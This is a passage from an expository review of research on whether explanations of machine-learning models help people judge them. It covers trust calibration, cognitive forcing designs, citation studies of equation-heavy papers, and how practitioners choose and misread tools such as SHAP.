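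These figures are imprecise because each group made only about 200 judgments, and the table covers only some of them. The overall results also don't support the researchers' claim that reasoning and one-sided arguments raised false trust above the level for answers alone. By their own measure, false trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3 percent, compared with 41.9 percent for the full reasoning and 43.9 percent for the one-sided argument.

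Showing people arguments for and against the model's answer gave the most promising result. They accepted 46.9 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 54.2 percent for people who saw only the answer, and they also accepted more of the right ones. Two opposing arguments are not the simplest form of explanation, but the researchers did not measure cognitive effort, so it is unclear how much harder they were to use.

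### When understanding a model lowers trust in it

An easier explanation can also lead people to expect more mistakes. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) found this when comparing explanations of a model that recommended whether to approve loans. The model favored men. In one set of test cases, it recommended approving loans for 24 percent of men and 1.4 percent of women.

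The researchers ran several online experiments with 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. In the first set, 438 people each saw seven loan decisions with one of six kinds of chart from five explanation tools. SHAP supplied two of the charts, which, like those from LIME and ELI5, show how much each feature contributed. Anchors gives a rule, and Ceteris-Paribus profiles show how the prediction would change if one feature changed.

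Participants answered questions about what the model had decided, which feature mattered most and which features pushed the decision in each direction. They also said whether the model seemed biased and how much they trusted it. The table gives average total scores. Higher scores mean better comprehension, more perceived bias and more trust.

| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
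| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-Paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People trusted the model most when they saw the two kinds of chart they understood least. Across individuals, comprehension and trust had a modest correlation of −0.28. Kaufman and colleagues found that perceived bias explained this correlation, since comprehension had no significant relationship with trust once they controlled for it. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust, which together amount to about 0.63 fewer points of trust for each point of comprehension.

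The model treated applicants differently because of their sex, so lower trust was the right response. People who understood the charts were more likely to notice this unequal treatment. If they had noticed it and still trusted the model as much as before, the explanation would not have helped them judge the model.

A further experiment tested whether people given a clear explanation would trust a better model more. The researchers combined the most helpful parts of the charts into a new chart, then used it to explain either the original model or one they had trained to treat men and women, and older and younger people, more equally. People trusted the fairer model more, by 0.44 standard deviations.

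But the design of a chart could also change trust when the model stayed the same. In another experiment, one version of the new chart showed extra graphs when people moved the mouse over a feature, and a simpler version left out the axes. People saw less bias with the more complicated version and trusted the model about 0.2 standard deviations more, although they understood both versions almost equally well. The simpler explanation lowered trust by making a real fault more noticeable.

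This flaw was unusually easy to recognize. Sex was one of only five features, and some people suspected discrimination even in the fairer model because it included sex or age. A scientist's model may have a subtler fault, such as recognizing which scanner took an image instead of detecting the disease. Someone who didn't know that hospitals use different scanners could understand the explanation and still see nothing wrong. The comprehension questions favored charts that print each feature's contribution. All the measures of trust were self-reports, so the experiments don't show whether anyone would have relied on the model less.

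### Making people think before they accept an answer

Before the maze experiments, researchers tried to reduce overreliance by changing when people see an AI's answer. These designs, called cognitive forcing functions, prompt people to think before they accept the answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them on a nutrition task. Participants saw a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

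One design made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds, and a third showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately. They analyzed results from 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 percent of the time with the ordinary designs and 48 percent with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time with the ordinary designs, 27 percent with the forcing designs, and 49 percent with no AI. Across all the meals, people did about equally well with both kinds of design, so the forcing designs probably made them benefit less from correct suggestions.

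People liked the forcing designs somewhat less, but the evidence is weaker than many summaries of the study suggest. On five-point scales, average trust was 3.72 with forcing designs and 3.91 with ordinary ones, and average willingness to use the system frequently was 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was statistically significant overall, but both were significant among the half of participants who most enjoyed demanding thinking, whose decisions also improved most. Participants found the forcing designs more complex but rated the task equally difficult with both kinds.

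Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing designs work by making it harder to accept an answer without checking it. An easy-to-check explanation instead makes mistakes easier to find, which may be a better way to get the same result. A test on two tasks with checkable answers, finding shortest routes and correcting text, supports this. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, explanations that gave part of the solution reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but complete explanations reduced it more.

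Later results with forcing designs have been mixed. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje and colleagues (2026) found that delaying an AI's advice and showing it selectively made people less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to disregard correct advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

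### Trust and satisfaction as measures of an explanation

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people how much they trust the model or how helpful they found the explanation. These ratings can help predict whether people will be willing to use a tool, but they are poor measures of whether an explanation is good, because trust may rise when a model deserves it or when an explanation hides the model's faults.

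Helpfulness ratings have the same weakness, because a high rating can go with better or worse judgment. Palod and colleagues found that people rated the one-sided argument helpful 83 percent of the time, more often than any other explanation, and the full reasoning only 56.5 percent of the time. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers as correct, but only 55.8 percent of their judgments were right. When they found it unhelpful, 66.7 percent of their judgments were right. With arguments for and against, by contrast, people judged the answers more accurately when they found the explanation helpful.

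Buçinca and colleagues also found that when their AI was wrong, people did worst with the designs they trusted and preferred most. High ratings can therefore be misleading, and so can speed. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) found that practitioners worked much faster but less accurately with interpretability tools.

A better test includes outputs that the researchers know to be wrong and separately measures how often people accept right outputs and wrong ones. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right outputs from 70 to 80 percent and acceptance of wrong ones from 40 to 50 percent. Stated trust would probably rise, but the gap would still be 30 points, so people would be no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a formal score for this ability, so that developers can compare the justifications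 that language models write.

Researchers can adapt Kaufman and colleagues' comparison to tools that explain a whole model by showing people both a sound model and one with a known fault. Trust is a useful measure here because a good explanation should raise it for the sound model and lower it for the faulty one. Scientists could run the same test by planting a misleading pattern in simulated data and asking colleagues which model they would use.

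## Do researchers make more use of findings that are easier to read?

Experiments on explanations of models have rarely tested working scientists. But scientists cite the papers they draw on, so citation counts can suggest whether they make less use of papers that are harder to read. This evidence concerns ordinary research papers, so it bears only indirectly on explanations of machine-learning results. A scientist can skip a difficult paper and read another on the same subject, while someone who wants to know why a model made a prediction may have only one explanation to read.

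### Equations in biology papers

Most biologists do experiments or fieldwork, but they depend on mathematical theory for predictions to test. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, examined whether biologists neglect papers that are full of equations. They counted the equations set on their own lines in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998. The papers averaged 0.43 equations per page, and the densest had 7.29. By May 2011, the papers had an average of about 45 citations each, excluding self-citations.

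Fawcett and Higginson found that papers received 28 percent fewer citations for each additional equation per page in the main text, after adjusting for journal and length. Equations in an appendix made no clear difference.

They expected the drop to come from readers who do not work on theory. To test this, they classed a citing paper as theoretical if its title or abstract contained the word "model" or a variant of it, except in common phrases such as "model organism". This rule was right for 84.5 percent of the 200 papers they checked by hand. Citations from nontheoretical papers, which made up 78 percent of the total, fell by 35 percent for each additional equation per page. Citations from theoretical papers did not fall, and among papers of ten pages or more they rose with the density of equations.

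The drop is probably smaller than 28 percent for a paper of ordinary length. The statistical model let the effect of equations vary with length, and its coefficients make sense only if 28 percent is the estimate for a paper of almost no length. Each page then multiplies the effect by about 1.02. For a ten-page paper, that gives

0.72 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 0.88

or about 12 percent fewer citations for each additional equation per page. The same calculation gives about 21 percent fewer citations from nontheoretical papers and 29 percent more from theoretical ones. These figures are rough, because the variation with length was not statistically significant in this version of the analysis. But the simple averages also suggest that equations matter more in short papers. Among papers under ten pages, those with more than one equation per page got less than half as many nontheoretical citations as those with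 few or none. Among longer papers, those without equations did best, but beyond that the number of equations seemed to make no difference.

The result for appendices is uncertain too. The estimate was 1 percent fewer citations for each additional appendix equation per page, with a margin of error from 35 percent fewer to 52 percent more. That range includes the 28 percent drop for the main text, so moving equations to an appendix may help less than the estimate suggests.

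### What the critics said

The journal published four letters in response in November 2012. Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, pointed out that biologists may be less interested in theory than in experiments. Most new theories are probably wrong, so a biologist could reasonably wait for evidence before citing even a clearly written one. Papers with more equations also tend to contain more theory, and citation counts cannot separate their effects.

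Fawcett and Higginson partly addressed this in their original analysis. Among the 247 papers with at least one equation, those with a higher density of equations still tended to have fewer citations, so the result did not come only from comparing papers with and without mathematics. But the papers with the most equations in that group may also have been the most theoretical.

Gibbons also reanalyzed the data with a model that let the effect of equations differ between journals, and it fitted the citation counts better. In *The American Naturalist*, which publishes more theory than at least one of the other two journals, papers with more equations per page were cited more. He estimated that citations roughly doubled for each additional equation per page, although this figure may also apply only to very short papers. Like the pattern in citations from theoretical papers, this result suggests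 that readers who work with mathematics don't avoid it.

Another objection is that a citation does not show that anyone understood the paper. *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology* (Chitnis and Smith, 2012) contrasts a paper that new work builds on with one that appears in a long list of references to show awareness of the field. Each counts as one citation. *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists* (Fernandes, 2012) gives the example of BLAST, a program for finding similar genetic sequences. The paper describing BLAST had 32,000 citations and few equations, yet biologists routinely misinterpret the program's scores.

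Difficult writing may reduce understanding without reducing use. *Shedding light on the ‘dark side’ of phylogenetic comparative methods* describes this problem in statistical methods that compare species while accounting for their shared ancestry. Researchers have documented most of the methods' assumptions, but often in long papers full of equations, where even experienced users can have trouble finding them. A biologist can run the software for a method and cite the paper that introduced it without knowing when the method fails.

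Chitnis and Smith blamed readers' lack of mathematical training and opposed moving equations to appendices. They argued that authors would explain the equations less carefully there, reviewers would be less likely to check them, and readers would try less hard to understand them. A description can also be easy to read but too vague for other scientists to build on. Chitnis and Smith had once described a model of malaria immunity entirely through analogies, but they could not later turn it into a formal model, which made it almost useless for further research.

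Fawcett and Higginson replied that training readers and writing more clearly are complementary. In comments on the blog Southern Fried Science, they said they did not want scientists to remove equations. They recommended adding text to explain the assumptions and implications of the mathematics, or moving less fundamental equations to an appendix. Adding such text makes a paper longer but is meant to make it easier to understand, much as connecting rules helped readers of the blizzard explanation.

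### The same question in physics

If equations reduce citations in biology only because biologists lack mathematical training, they should not reduce citations in physics. In *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2015) examined 1,000 articles from a 2005 volume of *Physical Review Letters* and 1,000 from a 2010 volume. The journal limits articles to about four pages and has no appendices, so differences in length could hardly have affected the results. They plotted average citations against the density of equations, but citation counts varied so widely that they saw no clear trend.

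Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’*, objected that looking at a chart is not a statistical test. They analyzed the same articles with the method they had used for biology and found 6 percent fewer citations for each additional equation per page. For articles with fewer than 100 citations, the drop was 8 percent. The effect was much smaller than in biology, where the coefficients imply a drop of about 22 percent for a four-page paper. Physicists' training may explain the difference, but their papers also contain more equations, and one more may matter less on a page that already has several.

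Higginson and Fawcett also estimated the effect of halving the density of equations in 45 articles that had 50 to 100 citations each and at least two equations per page. They calculated that this would have brought the articles another 476 citations, or 17 percent of their total. The estimate holds only if the equations themselves put readers off, which the data cannot establish. Kollmer's group made this objection in *Reply to comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’* (2016) and also argued that the data were too noisy to show a reliable trend. On whether there is a trend, the formal test is better evidence than the charts, because noisy data can still contain a small average effect.

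The two sides also disagree about why the trend would exist. Fawcett suggested in Physics World's *Do physicists avoid reading papers with lots of equations?* (2016) that busy scientists may skip articles that take too much effort. Kollmer replied that experimental and theoretical fields differ in size, which could produce the same correlation. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued on her blog, Backreaction, that specialized papers have fewer readers and more equations. She added that scientists who know the equations may find extra text more of a burden than the equations.

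Papers with more jargon get more citations in some fields and fewer in others, but they nearly always have less influence outside their own field. Specialists already know the terms, so a word that saves them effort can make a paper much harder for outsiders to read.

Readability may matter most when scientists have several similar papers to choose from. *On the makeup of high-impact reviews in ecology* argues that this is common in ecology, where results are rarely conclusive and many papers on a topic report comparable findings. *Do citations and impact factors relate to the real numbers in publications?* (Lortie, Aarssen and colleagues, 2012) examined close to 1,500 publications in ecology and evolution and found that studies with larger effects did not get more citations. The quality of the writing could therefore affect which papers get cited, but so could many other things, such as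 the authors' reputation.

### Rating research that is hard to follow

People asked to judge the quality of research can rate it more highly when it is harder to understand. After moving from pure mathematics to social science, Kimmo Eriksson came to suspect that some researchers in his new field used equations to impress. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he tested whether this works, using 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. He recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 88 percent had a master's degree rather than a doctorate.

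Participants read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence followed by an equation to one of the two, chosen at random. The sentence said that the researchers had developed a mathematical model of "sequential effects". He had adapted the addition from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and it made no sense in either abstract. Participants rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100. The table shows how many more points they gave the abstract with the equation.

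| Area of degree | Participants | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The advantage was statistically significant for the last two groups and for the sample as a whole. It did not appear among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, and that group was large enough to make an effect as large as 6.6 points unlikely. The medical group had only 16 participants, so an effect of that size could have gone undetected. Experience of reading research did not reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

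Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical skills cannot evaluate an equation critically, but he did not test participants' skills, and the groups may have differed in other ways. Direct replications of his study are hard to find. The closest parallel he cites is a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues, which found that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological findings more satisfying to nonexperts but not to neuroscientists. Later attempts to repeat related findings suggest that adding a brain image without the neuroscientific text may not be enough to produce such an effect.

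Even within their own field, researchers can mistake length for quality, as members of the public did with long answers from language models. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) describes a randomized experiment in which reviewers and the senior reviewers who oversee them evaluated reviews of research papers. Some saw the original review, and others saw a version that the experimenters had lengthened without adding anything useful. The longer versions scored 4.29 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals, and the effect was about as large among the senior reviewers. The longer versions also scored higher on every specific criterion, especially how thoroughly they covered the paper. The experiment varied length rather than difficulty, so it doesn't show that researchers are more impressed by writing that is harder to understand.

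### Admired but not used

Researchers may therefore rate hard material more highly but use it less. This is possible because rating a finding takes less work than using it. Someone can rate an abstract in a minute without understanding its equation, and may even take the equation as a sign of the authors' skill. To build on the result, they have to work out what the equation means, and its difficulty becomes an obstacle.

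Experts' opinions of papers can differ from how often other scientists cite them. *Citations versus expert opinions* (2020) compared the mathematics articles that experts had selected for special reviews with those that had the most citations. In both mathematics and biology, the two kinds of selection shared less than 3 percent of their variance, a correlation of at most about 0.17. The mathematics articles were all highly distinguished, so the correlation might be stronger across a wider range of papers.

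Even so, the evidence does not show that the same researcher would admire a difficult finding and then neglect it. The citations came from working biologists and physicists, while the people most impressed by the meaningless equation had degrees in other subjects and rated work on topics they may never have studied. None of these studies measured both ratings and use. An experiment could give scientists an easier or a harder account of the same result in their own field, ask them to rate it, and then record whether they chose to base a follow-up study on it. For a machine-learning result, the two accounts could be explanations of the same model, if they were equally faithful to it.

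## Do data scientists and scientists choose explanation tools because they are easy?

A scientist who has trained a model can usually choose among several tools to explain it. If ease decides which tool people choose, they should give it as a reason and be more willing to act on results from tools they find easier. Most of the evidence comes from data scientists, who build models for a living, and much less comes from scientists who use models to study something else.

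### What researchers use

SHAP seems to be the usual choice when scientists use explanations to form hypotheses. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, searched Scopus, a database of research papers, for articles that mentioned explainable machine learning together with a field such as physics, chemistry or neuroscience. From the 1,151 results, a language model picked out 111 whose abstracts seemed to use explanations to propose new scientific hypotheses. The researchers checked these by hand and counted 56 that did, of which 39 (70 percent) used SHAP.

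The true share is probably lower, because "SHAP" was one of the three search terms for explainable machine learning. A paper that used SHAP could enter the sample just by naming it, while a paper that used another method had to include the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" or "interpretable machine learning". Rawal and colleagues also propose a rival to SHAP. Their count is enough to show that a good deal of research relies on tools of this kind, which they say was their only aim.

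Even a perfect count would not show why scientists choose SHAP. They may choose it because it works with almost any model, because free software produces the charts, or because they already know how to use it from an earlier project. Reviewers and regulators may also expect it. According to Rawal and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency recommends measures such as SHAP and LIME, another attribution method, for reviewing and monitoring models that people cannot read directly, so a drug company could use either method on that advice without finding it easy.

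"Easy" can also mean different things. A chart may be easy to read even if few people understand the calculation behind it, and software may be easy to install but slow to run. In Rawal and colleagues' tests on tables of data, SHAP usually took less than a second per prediction on a laptop. With a language model that predicts court rulings, it took an average of 22 minutes. SHAP is therefore convenient for tables of measurements, which are common in science, but its speed doesn't affect how much effort readers need to understand its explanations.

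### When explanation methods disagree

The most direct evidence of why data scientists choose explanation tools comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), which reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. All 25 used attribution methods in their daily work, and 22 said they almost always applied more than one to the same prediction. This takes more work than using one method, so those 22 were not simply looking for the least effort.

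They did save effort when reading, though, typically by looking at only the top 5 to 10 features. Twenty-one of them called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation. Most also checked the order of those features and whether each one counted for or against the prediction. Almost all ignored the exact scores, because different methods calculate them on different scales. Since these readers use only part of a long explanation, a complexity score based on every feature may overestimate how much they have to take in.

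Twenty-one of the 25 had often seen methods disagree about a prediction. To measure this, Krishna and colleagues compared the top k features from two methods:

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

Suppose two methods each list the five traits that mattered most in classifying a mushroom, and four traits appear in both lists. Their feature agreement is 4/5 = 0.8. If only two of those four have the same rank in both lists, a stricter measure called rank agreement is 2/5 = 0.4.

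The researchers used these and similar measures to compare six methods. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Agreement was much better in some other cases. When LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, ranked regions of photographs, their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Still, a scientist's choice of method may often change what they investigate next.

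Krishna and colleagues then asked another group which method they would rely on. Thirteen were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and 12 worked in industry. Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts. Both charts in a pair explained the same prediction about whether a criminal defendant would reoffend, and the page named the two methods. Krishna's team chose cases where the two methods' rankings agreed as closely as possible, but participants still said the charts mostly or completely disagreed 68 percent of the time.

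When participants saw any disagreement between two methods, they could choose one or answer "it depends". They picked KernelSHAP 66.7 percent of the time when it was an option. The average for all six methods was about 31 percent, since 38 percent of answers were "it depends" and the two methods in each pair shared the rest. The KernelSHAP figure comes from only about 40 comparisons, but the preference is large.

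Participants explained their choices in their own words. A third of the explanations (33 percent) appealed to a method's theory or to how recently its paper came out. Another 32 percent said that one chart matched intuition better, and 23 percent said that LIME and SHAP were better suited to tables. The reasons varied by method:

| Method chosen | Most common reasons |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Suits tables (36%), familiar (25%), better method overall (14%) |
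| LIME | Suits tables (54%), familiar or easier to interpret (15%) |
| SmoothGrad | The chart itself (58%), newer or better paper (33%) |
| Integrated Gradients | Better paper (86%) |

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients both estimate how much a small change in each input changes the prediction. Ease appears only once in the table, combined with familiarity, and the 15 percent is probably two answers out of 13.

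However, the study was a weak test of whether ease matters, because no method was much harder to read than another. Every method's scores appeared in the same kind of bar chart, with the same seven features. The result does show that people can strongly prefer SHAP even when its charts are no simpler than the alternatives. Reputation and habit probably explain much of this preference, because participants often gave reasons that did not mention the chart in front of them.

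The researchers also asked about everyday work, where some tools are easier to use than others. Of the 19 people who answered, 14 had seen methods disagree. Seven of these 14 used personal rules to choose a method, five described no way to resolve the disagreement, and two said they would use a measure such as faithfulness. The personal rules were based on ease of understanding, but also on ease of implementation, good documentation, sound theory and recent publication. One person preferred SHAP and LIME because they were easy to understand and had standard software, and another because their packages were well documented.

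These answers show that ease of understanding and easy access influence some practitioners' choice of tool. They can't show that either is the main reason, because only seven people described personal rules and their reasons varied. It is also unclear whether "easy to understand" referred to the charts or to the method. A person might choose SHAP because they understand the idea of dividing credit among features, even if they find its charts hard to read.

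### How data scientists use the tools they are given

Researchers can also study ease by comparing how people respond to different tools. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, compared SHAP with a generalized additive model (GAM), which people can read directly as one curve per feature. The SHAP charts explained a different model that was about equally accurate. Both models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

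The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore one of the models. They had planted several faults in the data. For example, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the model predict unusually high incomes at that age. Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six kinds of problem they were asked about, and four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

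Some participants used the charts to explain a fault away. One did not know why there was a jump at 38 but decided it made sense because the chart showed it so clearly. Others trusted a tool because other people used it. One said of SHAP, "I guess this is a publicly available tool... must be doing something right." Another admitted not fully understanding SHAP's scores but accepted them partly because the tool was popular. Because these people relied on popularity in place of understanding, it is still harder to infer from a tool's popularity that users find it easy.

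A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience then tested the two tools on a larger scale. Each participant saw charts from one tool, answered questions about them and completed a standard questionnaire on cognitive load. Compared with SHAP users, GAM users read the charts more accurately, felt more confident that they understood them and reported lower cognitive load.

Although GAMs were the easier tool, the researchers found no difference between GAM users and other participants in how ready they thought the models were for deployment or how reasonable they found the explanations. Of these studies, this one tests the question best because it measured both effort and willingness to act among people who do this kind of work. But with about 50 people in each group, the survey could have missed a modest difference. Participants also rated a model rather than choosing a tool, so we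 don't know which tool they would have picked for their next project.

The researchers also tested whether people would notice a nonsensical explanation. About half the participants saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, and the drop was larger with the GAM than with SHAP. The GAM's easier charts seem to have made people more skeptical when something was wrong, although few participants in any group said outright that they were suspicious.

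People could feel confident without knowing what the charts showed. Only 5.6 percent accurately described the score in charts of individual predictions, and 1.9 percent did so for each of the other kinds of chart. About half misunderstood the scores completely, often taking them for the model's predictions. Even so, about two-thirds of participants rated the models highly for readiness. One of the 11 data scientists in the earlier study complained that the charts "are made to make me think fast", although every detail in them required slow thought. Charts that seem easy may attract users without giving them much understanding.

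People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and rated the models as less ready to deploy. People who were more confident that the explanations were reasonable rated the models as more ready. Kaur and colleagues had not planned these comparisons. The pattern suggests that people's willingness to deploy a model depends more on how plausible its explanation seems than on how much effort the explanation takes to understand, but people who already liked a model may have judged its explanation more generously.

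### Settling for a good enough answer

The 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, which found that practitioners worked faster but less accurately with interpretability tools, also measured effort. The researchers gave 119 practitioners the income data and a model. One group had ordinary coding tools and had to make any charts themselves. Two groups had ready-made charts from a GAM or SHAP, and two had interactive tools for exploring the data and the model. Everyone answered the same five multiple-choice questions and rated their own effort from 1 to 7.

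| Tools | People | Minutes | Effort | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding tools | 25 | 19.7 | 4.16 | 59% |
| GAM charts | 24 | 3.9 | 3.29 | 44% |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 3.49 | 42% |
| Microsoft's interactive dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 4.47 | 41% |
| Google's interactive What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 4.72 | 42% |

Kaur and colleagues report that the 49 people with ready-made charts took a fifth as long as the 25 with ordinary tools and were 17 percent less accurate. The 17 percent is a difference in percentage points and applies to SHAP. For the GAM, the difference was 15 points. In relative terms, people with ready-made charts gave about a quarter fewer correct answers.

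The researchers attribute this to satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. They illustrate it with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived, and the question is which single change would reverse that prediction. Someone who is satisficing stops at the first answer that sounds right, such as raising the passenger's age to 70, because older passengers were less likely to survive. That change wouldn't reverse the prediction, because the passenger traveled first class, but lowering the fare to $10 would.

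To detect satisficing, the researchers wrote some answers that seemed plausible from a quick look at the charts or from common beliefs about income. Participants chose these answers 39 percent of the time with ordinary tools, and between 55 and 65 percent of the time with ready-made charts or interactive tools. Some of the plausible answers were correct, but most of the ones participants chose were wrong.

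The results for interactive tools are harder to explain. Participants who used them finished just as quickly as those with ready-made charts, did no better, and found the task harder, although Kaur and colleagues had predicted that interactive features would make people spend longer and answer more accurately. The researchers suggest that the tools were so burdensome that people fell back on shortcuts. That is plausible, and some participants did describe the tools as burdensome. But this account is difficult to prove wrong, because it predicts shortcuts both when a tool is easy and when it is hard.

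The experiment also doesn't show that low effort causes mistakes. People with interactive tools reported at least as much effort as those with ordinary tools but gave far fewer correct answers. The difference more likely comes from what they put their effort into. People with ordinary tools read more documentation and wrote more of their own code, which may have taught them about the data, while people with interactive tools had to navigate a crowded screen. The other groups didn't have to write that extra code, which explains part of the fivefold difference in speed.

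Participants received the same $25 gift card however well they did, so they had little reason to keep looking once they had an acceptable answer. Under the cost-benefit account of overreliance, they might have thought more careful work was worthwhile if their mistakes had had consequences. A scientist who expects other laboratories to test a finding has a stronger reason to check it.

In the same experiment, people with ordinary tools said they were more cautious about using the data and the model, and were less confident in their answers, than people with interpretability tools. Across all participants, those more willing to use the data and model tended to answer less accurately (correlation −0.28). These exploratory results suggest that people may choose a tool even if it doesn't help them understand their model. People who had spent more hours with such tools were less likely to choose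 a wrong answer that a chart merely suggested, but they were no less likely to satisfice overall.

### Experts and novices

If experience changes what people find easy, it may also change which explanations they want. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists as they explored the Titanic data with SHAP. The researchers classified most of them by their scores on a test of AI knowledge and checked the result in interviews. All were between 21 and 30 years old, so even the experts did not have decades of experience.

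Experts began with the purpose of the data, formed hypotheses and used SHAP to check them. They looked closely at one chart of each kind, skimmed similar ones and often wrote their own code. Novices moved quickly to SHAP and let its charts guide their exploration. One novice valued SHAP because it saved effort, saying that plotting everything by hand would have taken longer and that SHAP was easy to understand after some practice.

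The two groups also preferred different charts. Novices liked simple bar charts and described the denser ones as cluttered or noisy. Experts liked dense charts that let them compare many cases or see how features worked together. One expert called the bar charts too simplistic, and another worried that they could be biased. Experts wanted to draw their own conclusions, which was harder with a chart that made a single conclusion obvious.

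Some experts, however, complained that even SHAP's dense charts were harder to read than they needed to be, and one said that plotting passengers' ages would answer some questions more directly. Several said they distrusted SHAP because they could not tell how it calculated its scores. One wanted to know whether a score of −0.86 was a slope, meaning the change in the prediction for each unit of a feature. A shorter chart would not have helped these experts, because they needed an explanation of the calculation.

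After exploring the data, participants answered ten questions about the model. Novices got 80.9 percent right and experts 74.2 percent. The groups were small and their scores varied widely, so the 6.7-point difference could easily be due to chance. Naqvi and colleagues attribute it to novices studying the charts closely while experts skimmed them. Many of the questions were about interpreting SHAP charts, so close attention to the tool was more useful for answering them than doubts about whether it was right.

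Experts' caution could also lead them to underuse SHAP. Several blamed it for apparent biases that came from the data or the model, and used this as a reason to ignore it. Only two recognized that SHAP had helped to reveal the problem. Novices found SHAP helpful and were more open to surprising results, but they relied on it almost completely and so could overuse it.

### Scientists and other domain experts

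Data scientists know a lot about models but may know little about the subject a model describes, while chemists and doctors often know the subject well but little about models. The neurologists and general practitioners in earlier studies did not consistently favor the shortest or easiest explanations. But researchers had prepared those explanations, so the results don't show which software a doctor would choose.

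There is even less evidence about working scientists. Rawal and colleagues note that scientists have used methods such as SHAP to study turbulence, groundwater and mangrove forests, but counting such papers doesn't show why the scientists chose those methods. The closest evidence comes from the 13 academics in Krishna and colleagues' survey, but they chose between explanations of a defendant's risk score rather than explanations of their own research results.

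Few of these studies tested effort directly, and none gave scientists an easier and a harder tool and recorded which one they used for their own work. Both studies led by Kaur measured effort, but the researchers decided which tool each participant used. Krishna and colleagues let people choose but did not measure effort. Naqvi and colleagues recorded which SHAP charts people liked without offering them another tool.

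Scientists also often want a tool that helps them learn about the world and not just about the model, which may matter less to other users. Rawal and colleagues designed their method, Rule of Thumb, with this in mind. SHAP estimates how a prediction changes when a feature's value changes. Rule of Thumb instead estimates how much knowing a feature's value helps someone predict what the model will do. It can display its scores in the same charts as SHAP.

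The researchers compared the methods on a public diabetes dataset, which they had altered so that age was no longer correlated with the disease. SHAP and LIME still gave age some importance, while Rule of Thumb gave it almost none. A scientist looking for causes of diabetes could have wasted time investigating age. But the SHAP score may still describe the model correctly, because a model can use a feature in combination with others even if that feature alone predicts nothing.

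The two methods can also disagree about the direction of an effect. For one patient in the original data, Rule of Thumb showed age lowering the predicted risk of diabetes, while SHAP showed age raising it. Both methods' results were shown in the same kind of chart, with glucose as the most important feature. A doctor would find the two charts about equally easy to read, so could not choose between the methods on that basis.

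## Is being easy to understand a reason to believe an explanation?

Charts from SHAP and Rule of Thumb can be equally easy to read and still contradict each other, so ease doesn't guarantee that an explanation is right, though it could still be evidence that it is. The two main arguments for treating ease as evidence concern structural simplicity and processing ease, and they support different conclusions.

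### Simplicity as evidence

An explanation that requires fewer independent events is often more probable, which is why one disease is a better guess than two when all the diseases are equally rare. Short explanations can also be more probable because they contain fewer claims. "Odor affected this prediction" can't be less probable than "odor and gill size affected this prediction", because the second statement is true only if the first is. But a reader may take the short version to mean that only odor mattered, which is a different claim and could easily be false.

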